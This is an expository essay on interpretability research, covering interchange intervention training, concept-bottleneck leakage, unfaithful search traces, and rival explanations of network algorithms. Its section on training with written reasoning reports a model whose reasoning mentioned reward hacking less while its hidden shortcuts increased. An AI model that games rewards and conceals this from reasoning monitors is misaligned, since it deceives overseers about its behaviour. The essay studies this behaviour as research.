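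Suppose half of all solutions are correct and the first reading gives no clue which ones are. The first term is then 1 bit. If the judge is wrong 10% of the time, the second term is 0.47 bits. If the steps fully determine the verdict, the third term is zero, and the reasoning must carry at least 0.53 bits about the steps. But if knowing the steps would still leave a 20% chance of a wrong verdict, the third term is 0.72 bits. The right side is then negative, so the inequality doesn't guarantee that the reasoning carries any information about the steps.

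This is why the method should work better in mathematics than elsewhere, and it did. On tasks where agents use tools, the gains were only 2.5 to 5.4 points. The guarantee is also weaker than it looks, since 0.53 bits could mean only that the judge knows some step is wrong, not which one. One model drifted in this direction, as its verdicts kept improving while its ability to find the wrong step peaked and then declined.

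The method could remove much of the labelling cost that DeepSeek complained about. However, Fan and colleagues used the trained judge to choose among eight finished answers, not to train a model that solves problems. Training made the judge much better at checking steps, but it chose a correct answer only slightly more often, 73.3% of the time against 72.8% before training.

### The cost of discovery

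Discovering the algorithms a model has learned does not reduce its capability. For instance, researchers attach sparse autoencoders to a frozen model, whose weights stay fixed, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*. However, finding an explanation takes work, and the explanation may leave out part of what the model does.

Training sparse autoencoders takes a lot of compute. Gemma Scope (2024), Google DeepMind's public collection of them for the Gemma 2 models, took about 15% as much compute as training the nine-billion-weight model. That is several times the 3.5% that running a concept module adds, although developers can keep using the original model at its original speed. People then have to interpret the features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, this took hours for each short prompt and gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts.

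OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) measured what such features leave out of a much larger model, GPT-4. The researchers trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations, then replaced those activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. The replacement was only a test, so GPT-4 itself lost no capability. But an explanation based on these features would describe something closer to the weaker model, and researchers would still have to find out what most of the features mean and how they interact.

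Sutton's argument applies to discovery too. Discovery leaves training free to find the best algorithm, but explanations that take experts hours to produce will not keep up with models that grow by using more computation. Automated interpretation would help if its results are reliable.

### An experiment that would settle the cost

Guide Labs could begin by training the missing baseline for Steerling-8B, a model with the same network, data and training schedule but no concept module. The original run took about 160,000 GPU-hours, or three weeks on 320 chips, so another company or a well-funded university could also train the baseline. The comparison should measure what multiple of the baseline's compute the model with the module needs to reach the same loss. Repeating it with ten and then a hundred times the compute would show whether this multiple grows. Each comparison should include several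 limits on the remainder, since a model that ignores its concepts will need little extra compute without showing how much is needed to use them.

The twin would also allow a comparison with discovery. Researchers could use the compute saved by leaving out the module to explain the twin, then test whether that explanation predicts the effects of changes inside the twin better than the imposed algorithm predicts them inside the model with the module. For process supervision, the equivalent experiment would train one large model several times with each kind of reward and include labels and reward models in the budget.

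## Whether a trained network really follows the imposed algorithm

Imposing an algorithm on a network is worthwhile only if the network relies on it. Training pushes the network to meet a specification, but the specification rarely rules out all other computation. The network can therefore do part or most of the task in other ways, even while every metric the developers track looks right. Researchers have found this in networks trained to follow whole programs, lists of concepts and written steps.

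### Computation outside the mapping

Interchange intervention training (IIT) never swaps activations outside the mapping. *InterpBench* gives the example of a program that computes 3x + 2 and a network with three internal nodes, only one of which is in the mapping. After IIT, the network can give perfect answers and pass every swap on the mapped node while the other two nodes still affect the output.

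Suppose the mapped node holds 3x, the second node holds x, the third holds 2 − x, and the network adds them up to get 3x + 2. With x = 1 as base and x = 4 as source, swapping the mapped node gives 12 + 1 + 1 = 14, which is the program's answer for 4. Every such swap succeeds because the second and third nodes always add up to 2. But swapping only the second node gives 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, when the answer for the base is 5. Someone who trusted the mapping would think the second and third nodes did nothing, although together they supply the 2, and their x terms have to cancel.

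The remedy, Strict IIT, adds a loss for nodes outside the mapping:

$$\sum_{b,s}\mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \mathrm{Int}(N,b,s,U)\big)$$

Here U is a node outside the mapping and y_b is the correct answer for the base input. The training program picks such a node at random, overwrites it with its value from the source run, and penalises the network if its output moves away from y_b. In the example, the target after swapping the second node would be 5, so training would reduce that node's influence. Training also uses the usual IIT loss and a loss on ordinary answers.

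The researchers used both IIT and Strict IIT to train small transformers to follow 16 short programs. They trained every network until its interchange intervention accuracy was 100% on validation data. After plain IIT, nodes outside the mapping still often changed the output, so a network can score perfectly on IIT's own measure even when the mapping is a wrong account of how it works. After Strict IIT, swapping any one of these outside nodes changed the output in less than 1% of cases in 12 of the 16 networks, and in at most 9% of cases in the other four.

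Strict IIT makes the outside nodes constant only on inputs from the task. In the example, a node that always held 2 on those inputs would pass, since every source gives the same 2, but it could take another value on an unfamiliar input. The researchers looked for such constant contributions by setting nodes to zero. In one network, half of the outside nodes then changed the output at least 75% of the time. This may mean that the networks do not entirely follow their programs, but setting activations to zero is a notoriously unreliable test because it can put a network in a state it never normally reaches. Replacing single outside nodes with their average values had almost no effect.

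The strict loss also assumes that the program accounts for the whole output. The program Geiger and colleagues imposed on BERT had a single intermediate variable, so the unmapped parts had to carry all the other information from the two sentences. Penalising all of their effects would have made the task impossible. A general language model uses the same parts for so many tasks that it would be even harder to say which effects from outside the program are legitimate.

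### Extra information in a concept

Every answer in a strict concept bottleneck has to pass through the concept units, so there are no parts outside the mapping to worry about. The problem is leakage within the units.

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand et al., 2026) gives an example from a model that sorts news articles into sport, music, food and technology. Early in training, the model's "athletic performance" concept was most active for sport, as it should be. But its typical value also differed among the other three categories, although athletic performance is no more relevant to food than to music. Values of, say, 0.00 for food, 0.05 for music and 0.10 for technology would all look like a correct "absent", yet the final layer could use them to tell the categories apart.

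To measure leakage, Moreau and colleagues compare how much the predicted concept ĉ reveals about the answer y with how much the true concept c reveals:

$$\max\Big(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c;y)-I(c;y)}{H(y)}\Big)$$

I is the information that one quantity carries about another, and H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer. If the four categories are equally common, H(y) is 2 bits. A true concept present in all sports articles and no others carries 0.81 bits. The leaky values above, with a high value for sport, identify the category completely, so they carry 2 bits. The leakage is (2 − 0.81)/2, or about 0.6.

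The usual concept loss does not prevent a unit from encoding more than its concept. In the extreme case, a unit could encode the whole image and still predict its concept perfectly, which is why Almudévar and colleagues say that concept bottleneck models never had a bottleneck.

Their remedy adds a loss that makes each unit predictable from its concept alone. For a yes-or-no concept, this loss pulls the unit towards 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. Training also adds random noise to the unit, which makes small differences around those two values hard to read.

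In one of their tests, the network had to name an object's shape in simple computer-drawn scenes. The concept list covered other properties that reveal little about the shape, but left out the orientation and the colours of the floor and walls. The first two columns of figures show the share of uncertainty about these omitted properties that the network's internal representation removed, beyond what the true concepts reveal.

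| Model | Floor and wall colours (%) | Orientation (%) | Shape named correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 45.5 | 42.7 | 100.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 18.1 | 20.6 | 100.0 |
| With weak leakage penalty | 2.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| With medium penalty | 0.2 | 0.0 | 32.2 |
| With strong penalty | 0.0 | 0.0 | 30.1 |

The standard bottleneck named every shape correctly from concepts that are barely related to shape, so the information must have leaked. The weak penalty removed nearly all of the measured leakage, but accuracy stayed at 100%, which means information about shape was still leaking. A leakage test that covers only a few chosen properties can miss the most important one. Accuracy fell to about 30% under the stronger penalties, which is probably close to the best accuracy possible from the listed concepts alone.

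The penalty was less effective on photographs. In a test on bird photographs, the strong version lowered accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5% and reduced the measured leakage from 3.8% to 2.4%. Almudévar and colleagues accept that it is hard to remove all the extra information for such varied images.

Moreau and colleagues instead add the square of their leakage measure, without the cut-off at zero, to the training loss. On the news articles, this reduced leakage from 0.279 to 0.075 and lowered accuracy only from 98.2% to 98.0%. They also let the final layer learn a curve for each concept, because a network tends to put extra information into the concepts when its final layer is too simple. Their model kept improving as they replaced more of the predicted concepts with true values. The accuracy of one competing model fell, presumably because the corrections erased leaked information that it had been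 using.

On birds, their smaller model was right 79.3% of the time, compared with 91.3% for a network without a bottleneck, so the method can still reduce accuracy considerably. The penalty also applies to each concept separately, so two units might each reveal nothing extra about the answer but identify it when the final layer combines them.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

A model can also give accurate answers when its concepts are wrong. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) studied models that keep an existing network frozen and add a small layer to read concepts from its activations. Like De Santis and colleagues, they found that meaningless "concepts" could give competitive accuracy, and they explained why. Suppose a network has two activations, a and b, and the random concepts are a + 2b and 3a − b. If these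 equal 5 and 1, then a must be 1 and b must be 2, so the final layer can recover the original activations whatever the concepts are called.

To see how well such models detect real concepts, the researchers used artificial images of objects in 36 classes, with known shapes, colours and textures. They trained concept layers on labels from different sources, then compared each model's learned final layer with the correct rule for getting from concepts to classes.

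| Training for the concept layer | Concepts right (%) | Classes right, learned final layer (%) | Classes right, correct rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, images from the task | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Same, with 25% random errors in the labels | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| True labels, visually different images | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| Labels from CLIP, an image and text model | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| Labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85 | 100 | 4 |

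The learned final layers hid the problem by adapting to whatever the concept units contained. Random labelling errors did little harm because they mostly cancelled out in training. But the detector made consistent errors, and the concept layer learned to copy them. With the correct rule, the model trained on the detector's labels did hardly better than guessing. A user who saw only its perfect accuracy with the learned final layers would have had no reason to doubt its explanations.

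### A defence of leakage

Real concept lists are usually incomplete. If a list for classifying animals leaves out scales, a model that uses only the listed concepts will have trouble recognising reptiles. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that an accurate model must get the missing information some other way, and that some leakage is benign.

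For leakage to be benign, the representation as a whole must contain the relevant information that the concepts miss, and the information about each concept must be in the component that a person overwrites when correcting that concept. To encourage this, training overwrites all the concepts with their true values and still requires the right answer, so the network learns to use the corrected concepts together with the other information.

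Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on birds with only 22 concepts and a residual channel of 500 unlabelled numbers. The model identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for a strict bottleneck, and detected the concepts about equally well. Correcting its concept predictions also improved its answers. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights in the final layers of the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, almost as many as the 4.5 that matched between two strict models trained from different random starting points. Without the extra training, only 2.0 matched.

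This is a good argument for leakage if the user wants an accurate tool that people can correct, but a weaker one for trusting the concepts as an explanation. Many small weights can together outweigh five large ones, and the 26-percentage-point gap in accuracy suggests that the unlabelled numbers decide many of the answers. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions from an incomplete list of concepts. But a strict model's answers depend only on its concept values, so those values explain how it reached an answer, even a wrong one.

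Espinosa Zarlenga also leaves aside the worry that leaked information lets a model rely on misleading shortcuts, treating it as a legitimate concern about neural networks in general. But this is the main concern for someone who wants to know whether a network follows the imposed algorithm. It is easier to address if the extra information has its own channel, as in Steerling-8B, because people can then measure how much that channel contributes. If the information is instead mixed into a unit named after a single concept, the unit's name doesn't show that it is there.

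### Search traces that do not follow the search

Written steps give a network even more freedom, and it is hard to check whether reasoning in ordinary language is valid. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) therefore used a task for which a program can check every step. They trained half-billion-weight transformers from scratch to find the shortest path through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid.

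In the training text, a trace of the search algorithm A\* came before each path. A\* keeps a list of cells to explore and scores each one by adding the number of steps taken to reach it to an estimate of the steps that remain. The estimate here is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal. A cell three steps from the start, and four columns and two rows from the goal, scores 3 + 6 = 9. A\* always explores the cell with the lowest score next. The trace records each cell when A\* adds it to the list and again when A\* has finished with it.

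Models trained on these traces solved many more mazes than models trained on the paths alone. But they often wrote an invalid trace followed by a correct path, so the path could not have come from the search the trace was supposed to record. The researchers then trained other models on mazes that were each paired with the trace of a different maze. These models performed about as well overall, and better on types of maze that were absent from training.

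Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths made the models more accurate but did not consistently make their traces more valid, and in some cases made them less valid. Trace length was also only weakly related to how much computation the maze required. *Position* (2025), from the same research group, suggests that traces may help because they give the model a consistent pattern to fit during training, regardless of what the traces mean.

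The swapped traces show that a model can benefit from writing steps unrelated to the problem, but the models trained on correct traces may still have used theirs, because the two groups may have learned different methods. A more direct test would be to change one step of a trace and check whether the path changes as A\* requires. Much larger language models may also use their written steps more than these small models did. Still, a good answer after plausible steps does not show that the model used them, so anyone who relies on such steps needs other evidence that it did.

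### Learned networks and compiled ones

*Mind The Gap* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2025) looks inside graph neural networks trained on algorithms. These networks store a list of numbers for each point in a graph and repeatedly update it with information from connected points. This design suits algorithms such as Bellman–Ford, which finds shortest routes. If points A and B are 2 and 5 from the start, and C is 3 from A and 1 from B, Bellman–Ford compares 2 + 3 with 5 + 1 and records the smaller total, 5, as C's distance from the start.

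The researchers first set a network's weights directly so that it ran the algorithm exactly, a method they call neural compilation. Their smallest network for Bellman–Ford has only about 500 weights and stores four numbers for each point, including the distance so far and whether the search has reached the point. They had to modify the standard design slightly, but the result shows that a network of this kind can easily represent the algorithm, so any failure to learn it is due to training.

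They then compared the compiled networks with networks trained on the algorithms' inputs, outputs and intermediate values. The tests included graphs larger than those seen in training.

| Algorithm | Score when trained with intermediate values (%) | Score when trained without them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 94.8 | 98.7 |
| Bellman–Ford | 86.6 | 90.1 |
| Depth-first search | 11.8 | 16.5 |

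The first column combines runs with slightly different settings, so the small differences between the columns may not mean much. But the networks clearly did not need the intermediate values to learn the first two algorithms. Networks trained on those values predicted them well only for the first few steps, and their attention resembled that of the compiled networks only at the beginning. The more accurate networks were not reliably closer to the true algorithm across training runs. Depth-first search has to explore one branch at a time, and the networks did well on it only for graphs of sizes they had seen in training.

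A learned network could run the same algorithm as the compiled one in a different form, so the comparison of attention is not conclusive. The poor predictions of intermediate values are harder to explain this way, since any version of Bellman–Ford has to track distances. Saldyt and Kambhampati found a surprising amount of the computation in the layers that turn the final numbers into an answer. Someone who checked only the repeated updates, where the algorithm is supposed to run, would have missed it.

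The compiled networks started with the right algorithm, but when the researchers trained them further, some moved away from it, depending on the order of the training examples. A developer who imposes an algorithm therefore needs to test the network again after any later training.

### Training on written reasoning

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case where training on a model's written reasoning made that reasoning less informative. To estimate the effect of such training, Google analysed an existing small run that was not part of any production model. Google looked for reward hacking, which means earning a reward through a shortcut the developers did not intend.

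*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results showing that, over the course of training, terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which Google takes as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

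If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, there were 126 shortcuts at the end of the run for every 100 at the start. The model mentioned about 89 of the first 100 in its reasoning, but only about 80 of the later 126, so unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who judged the run only by the reasoning text would have seen an improvement while the behaviour got worse.

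This was one small run, and process supervision that rewards correct steps in mathematics need not have the same effect.

### What to measure before trusting an imposed algorithm

Before trusting an imposed algorithm, a user needs to know whether the parts of the network mapped to it have the effects it predicts, and how much the rest of the network contributes. When the algorithm is a program, checking this means swapping activations both inside and outside the mapping. Testers should swap the outside parts in groups as well as one at a time, because parts can compensate for each other or cancel each other out. They should also report the largest effect they find, since an average over many parts that have no effect can hide one that matters.

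For a concept model, testers can replace the predicted concepts with the true ones and check that the answers improve. If they know the correct rule for getting answers from concepts, they can use it in place of the learned final layer. A version with random concepts shows how accurate the model could be if its concepts had no meaning. If the model has a residual channel, the user also needs to know how much of each answer comes from that channel.

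For written reasoning, testers can change a step and see whether the later steps and the answer change accordingly. They also need to check the model's behaviour without relying on what it writes, as Google did when it looked for signs of hacking in the solutions.

At least some of these tests should play no part in training, because a good score on a measure used in training may show only that the network has learned to do well on that measure. *InterpBench* trained its networks with swaps and then tested them with averages and zeros. Only the tests with zeros showed that some outside nodes might still matter.

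How much influence from outside the imposed algorithm is acceptable depends on the network's use and on which inputs are affected. A bird guide would still be useful if the undescribed parts changed 1% of its answers at random. But in medicine, that 1% could include every case of a rare disease, and a doctor who relied on the imposed algorithm would then be wrong about those patients. Testers should therefore check which inputs are affected as well as how many.

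## Whether a discovered algorithm is the one the network runs

Someone who imposes an algorithm on a network at least knows which algorithm to test for. When people discover an algorithm instead, they can check their description of it only through tests, usually interventions. If a different algorithm would pass the same tests, passing them doesn't show which of the two the network runs.

Interchange intervention accuracy does not rule out such rival algorithms. Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that the measure uses only the answer an algorithm gives after a swap and ignores the algorithm's variables and rules. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026), even exact agreement under interventions does not show where in the network each variable is.

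### Two algorithms that pass the same test

In the earlier task with two pairs of shapes, the obvious program records whether the first pair matches (P) and whether the second pair matches (Q), then checks whether P and Q are equal. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) compares this program with a system that records P, works out the answer A directly from all four shapes, and outputs A. The system never stores Q or compares it with P.

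Q is 1 exactly when P and A are equal, so anyone who knows P and A can work out Q. A mapping can therefore describe the system's state by P and Q instead of P and A. To swap Q, researchers translate the state into P and Q, replace Q with its value from the source, and translate the result back into P and A.

| State | P | Q, by the mapping | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: only the first pair matches | 1 | 0 | 0 |
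| Source: only the second pair matches | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Base with Q from the source | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After the swap, the program compares 1 with 1 and answers 1, and the system also outputs 1. Their outputs agree for every base and source because translating back sets A to 1 exactly when P and Q are equal. The comparison therefore happens in the mapping, not in the system. The rival algorithm, which stores P and the answer and then outputs the answer, also scores 100% on the swaps and needs no translation.

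### A search through a tiny network

Rival algorithms can also pass when the mapping only picks out neurons. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

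The researchers ran each circuit by itself, and 85 gave the right answer for every input. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate whose value followed from the gates before it. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 0.5 when one is true and 1 when both are true. It computes "or" if activations above 0.25 count as true, and "and" if only those above 0.75 do. Choices like this gave each circuit about 536 interpretations on average, or 45,543 in total. The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for exclusive-or and using interchange interventions to look for them in the network. They found 159 mappings with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

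The figure of 45,543 overstates the number of rival algorithms, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. A circuit can also work by itself without being used by the full network, as Drori's nonsense task showed. The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss because they passed intervention tests. However, exclusive-or has only four possible inputs, so apart from added noise, each variable can be tested with only 16 swaps.

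Larger networks had more possible explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping. In a bigger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits. However, training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which use the same neurons for many tasks.

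### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a much more general result. If there is no restriction on the mapping, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- Someone could list the possible inputs one by one, as with texts and digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
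- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable in practice, though the condition on outputs can fail in theory for language models with large vocabularies. The example with shapes suggests why the theorem holds. If the activations identify the input, a mapping can use them to compute whatever the algorithm computes. If every output is also reachable, the mapping can then turn the result of a swap back into activations that lead to the algorithm's answer. Such a mapping is an extreme form of overfitting.

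The theorem guarantees that a mapping exists but not that anyone can find it, so the researchers also trained reversible neural networks to serve as mappings. On the task with two pairs, the most complex mappings reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on networks with random weights. The researchers also tested language models on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The mappings reached 100% on untrained models of every size. The theorem does not cover untrained models, because they do not solve the task. The mappings had presumably learned to do much of the task themselves.

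Training did not always find a mapping. For an algorithm that copies the first shape and computes the answer from the copy and the other shapes, accuracy stayed near 50%, probably because the mapping network was too small.

### Restricting the mapping

One reply is to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations of the activations. On the sentences about giving, rotations reached near-perfect accuracy only once the language model was fully trained. Muratore and Mathis use only linear mappings for this reason. This restriction would miss any variable that a network stores non-linearly. Some small networks do store variables this way, but in 2025 Geiger and colleagues knew of no example in a large pretrained language model.

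Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that linear mappings can mislead too. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, which adds two-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time. Earlier researchers had proposed that the model has a variable for carrying a 1 to the tens, but could not find it with rotations. If the variable exists, replacing its value in 27 + 64 with its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Such swaps worked with a slightly more flexible linear mapping.

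This can happen even if the network doesn't use a carry variable, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the network has already computed the tens digit of the answer, T, and also retains a number C that is 1 if there was a carry and 0 if not, but no later step uses C. For 27 + 64, T is 9 and C is 1. A mapping can treat T − C, which is 8, as the tens digit before carrying. If researchers hold that at 8, replace C with 0 and translate back, T becomes 8 + 0 = 8 and the answer becomes 81. Every such swap produces the answer that the carry algorithm predicts, although the network never adds C to anything. Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. The mapping connects a direction that distinguishes between inputs, here C, to an unrelated direction that changes the output, here T.

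To check whether Llama needed the two directions that the mapping used, researchers removed both. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of directions left it at about 99.1%. The researchers could also use the carry information to change answers by amounts other than 10, which no method of addition would require. In another language model, a similar mapping made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the small drop in accuracy is not conclusive by itself, but together these results are strong evidence that Llama does not use this carry variable.

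### New inputs and equivalent descriptions

Another reply is to test the mapping on new kinds of input. Sutter, Minder and colleagues fitted a mapping on sentences with one set of names. Its accuracy was low on sentences with other names, but not on new sentences with the original names.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a network implements, in a minimal sense, every algorithm that researchers can map onto it. They argue that a good explanation must also predict behaviour in new situations. If a child solves the task with two pairs of shapes by comparing the shapes within each pair and then comparing the results, the child should also succeed when one pair consists of arrows pointing up or down. A contrived mapping fitted to shapes doesn't support that prediction. This is a good reason to reject contrived mappings, but two natural explanations could still predict new cases equally well.

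Some researchers would accept two different algorithms as explanations of the same network. Méloux and colleagues mention that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different entities but make the same predictions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, March 2026) proposes treating two interpretations as equivalent when every network that implements one must also implement the other.

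One test compares two networks without prior knowledge of either algorithm. It alters parts of each network that don't affect the task, to produce variants that should still run the same algorithm. If the two networks share an algorithm, each should resemble its own variants no more closely than it resembles the other network. The test gives a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means that it cannot distinguish the networks. It can show that two networks work alike without identifying the algorithm that either one runs.

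### Finding where an explanation fails

An explanation's accuracy is hard to interpret when it falls between chance and 100%, because it doesn't show which inputs the explanation gets wrong. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a way to identify those inputs. They trained a small language model to evaluate "(a and b) or c", where each letter stands for a comparison between two tokens. The formula "(a or c) and (b or c)" always gives the same answer as the first.

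One place in the network seemed to hold the final answer, but only 78% of swaps there gave the expected result. The researchers linked two inputs if swaps between them worked in both directions, and looked for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs were linked. For most inputs in this group, a and b were not both true, so the answer was c.

This suggests that the place held only c. If so, a swap should fail only when c is false in the source and "a and b" differs between base and source. With random inputs, this happens about 19% of the time (0.5 × 0.375), so about 81% of swaps should succeed, close to the observed 78%. Li and colleagues then added "a and b" as a variable, found a place where swapping it worked almost every time, and repeated the process to find a. The alternative formula has no variable for "a and b", so this result favours the first formula.

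### How small networks combine permutations

Rival explanations have also caused a dispute. Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form another. Several teams trained networks with one hidden layer to take two rearrangements and output the single rearrangement equivalent to doing both in turn.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the network turns each rearrangement into a matrix and multiplies the matrices, a generalisation of the rotation method that Nanda's team had found for modular addition. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached what they call completely different conclusions. They found that almost every neuron sorts the rearrangements into a few classes, called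 cosets, and responds only to which class a rearrangement belongs to.

In one of their examples, a neuron helps to detect whether object 5 ends up in place 1. The first rearrangement moves object 5 to some place i, and the second moves whatever is in some place j to place 1. Object 5 therefore reaches place 1 only if i and j are equal. The neuron adds two numbers, one for i and one for j:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
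|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number if i is this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Number if j is this place | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The sum is zero exactly when i equals j. If i is 4 and j is 2, the sum is 4, so the neuron becomes active and rules out place 1. If i is 2 and j is 4, the sum is −4 and the neuron outputs zero, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. With such tests for all 25 combinations of object and place, the network can identify the result.

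In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a structure that both teams had missed. The network learns a small set of vectors, and the matrices in the first account rearrange these vectors among themselves. For five objects, there can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. A neuron's input depends only on which vector a rearrangement sends to a given position in the set, which explains why the neuron responds to classes. Wu and colleagues argue that neither earlier team had fully explained the network, although both had described something real.

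Wu and colleagues supported their explanation with a demanding test. Trying all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements gives a network's exact accuracy, but someone who understands the network should be able to guarantee a high accuracy with less computation. Their program uses the explanation to build an idealised network, then calculates how much the real one could differ from it. It ran three times as fast as trying every pair and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. The researchers could not obtain any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. More than half of the networks still lack a guarantee that strong, so the new explanation may also be incomplete, or the calculation may be too cautious.

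Stander and colleagues had already concluded from the disagreement that it is extremely difficult to be confident about an explanation, even in such a small and well-understood setting.

### Networks with known circuits

Researchers can judge a discovery method more easily on a network whose algorithm they already know, and they can create such a network by imposing the algorithm. *InterpBench* contains 86 small transformers, each trained by Strict IIT to follow a known circuit. GPT-4 wrote the programs for 26 of them, the programs for another 59 came from an existing collection, and the last network follows a simplified version of a circuit proposed for the sentences about giving.

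The benchmark's creators used 16 of these networks to compare methods for identifying a circuit's connections. A method's score is roughly the probability that it ranks a connection in the true circuit above one outside it.

| Method | How it chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Intervenes on connections and checks the effect | Joint first |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | Estimates effects from gradients at several points | Joint first |
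| Subnetwork probing on connections | Learns which connections to switch off | Close third |
| Subnetwork probing on nodes | Learns which nodes to switch off | Clearly behind ACDC |
| Attribution patching | Estimates effects from a single gradient | Poor |

An earlier comparison, which relied partly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, found no clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing. On *InterpBench*, ACDC would beat the node-based version of subnetwork probing in about 74% of random comparisons. However, the gradients in the benchmark's networks were unusually small, possibly because training continued until accuracy was perfect. This could have put some gradient-based methods at a disadvantage they would not have on ordinary networks.

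The *InterpBench* networks are fairly realistic for their size. A compiler can turn a program directly into a transformer, but most of the resulting weights are zero. *InterpBench* examines the weights of one of its networks and finds them distributed much as in an ordinarily trained network. ACDC's behavior on ordinary networks was also closer to its behavior on the *InterpBench* networks than to its behavior on compiled ones. But each *InterpBench* network does only one task and has too few features to test sparse autoencoders properly.

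The benchmark's creators regard it as a minimum standard, since a method that fails here is unlikely to succeed on a large language model. Passing it is less informative, because the scores measure only how well a method locates a circuit, not whether someone has described the circuit correctly. A person or a language model also thought of every program in the benchmark, so it cannot show whether a method would find something as unexpected as the pizza algorithm.

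Sun and Toneva used the same kind of training to check their test of equivalence. They wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. They then trained 100 networks to follow each algorithm. Networks trained on the same algorithm scored high on the test. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting networks and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks.

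The researchers then applied the test to the sentences about giving, using ordinary language models from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies, which had found different circuits in the two families. The researchers relied on the networks whose algorithms they knew to interpret the score of 0.13.

### Wrong explanations and incomplete ones

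An explanation can fail because it is wrong or because it is incomplete. The explanation based on a carry variable was wrong, since Llama added almost as well without the directions that variable depended on. The claim that one place in the logic model held the final answer was incomplete. It worked except when a and b were both true, and adding a variable accounted for those cases. The two early accounts of how networks combine rearrangements were also incomplete. Accuracy alone does not distinguish these failures, because a wrong explanation can pass nearly every swap and an incomplete one can fail many.

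The errors of an incomplete explanation usually follow a pattern that researchers can use to improve it. To detect a wrong explanation, they need evidence other than the swaps used to fit the mapping. They can remove the proposed variable and check whether the network gets worse at the task, or test the mapping on new kinds of input. They should also fit the same kind of mapping to an untrained network, and to an algorithm that nobody believes the network runs, such as one in which gender determines whether a verb is singular or plural. If these controls score as well as the proposed explanation, its score is not evidence for it.

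The most informative test is one where the proposed algorithm and its best available rival predict different results, as with the clock and pizza algorithms. For a very small network, researchers can also use the explanation to prove something about the network's behaviour. In a large model, they cannot rule out rivals that nobody has thought of, so passing more tests can make a claim more secure but cannot prove it.

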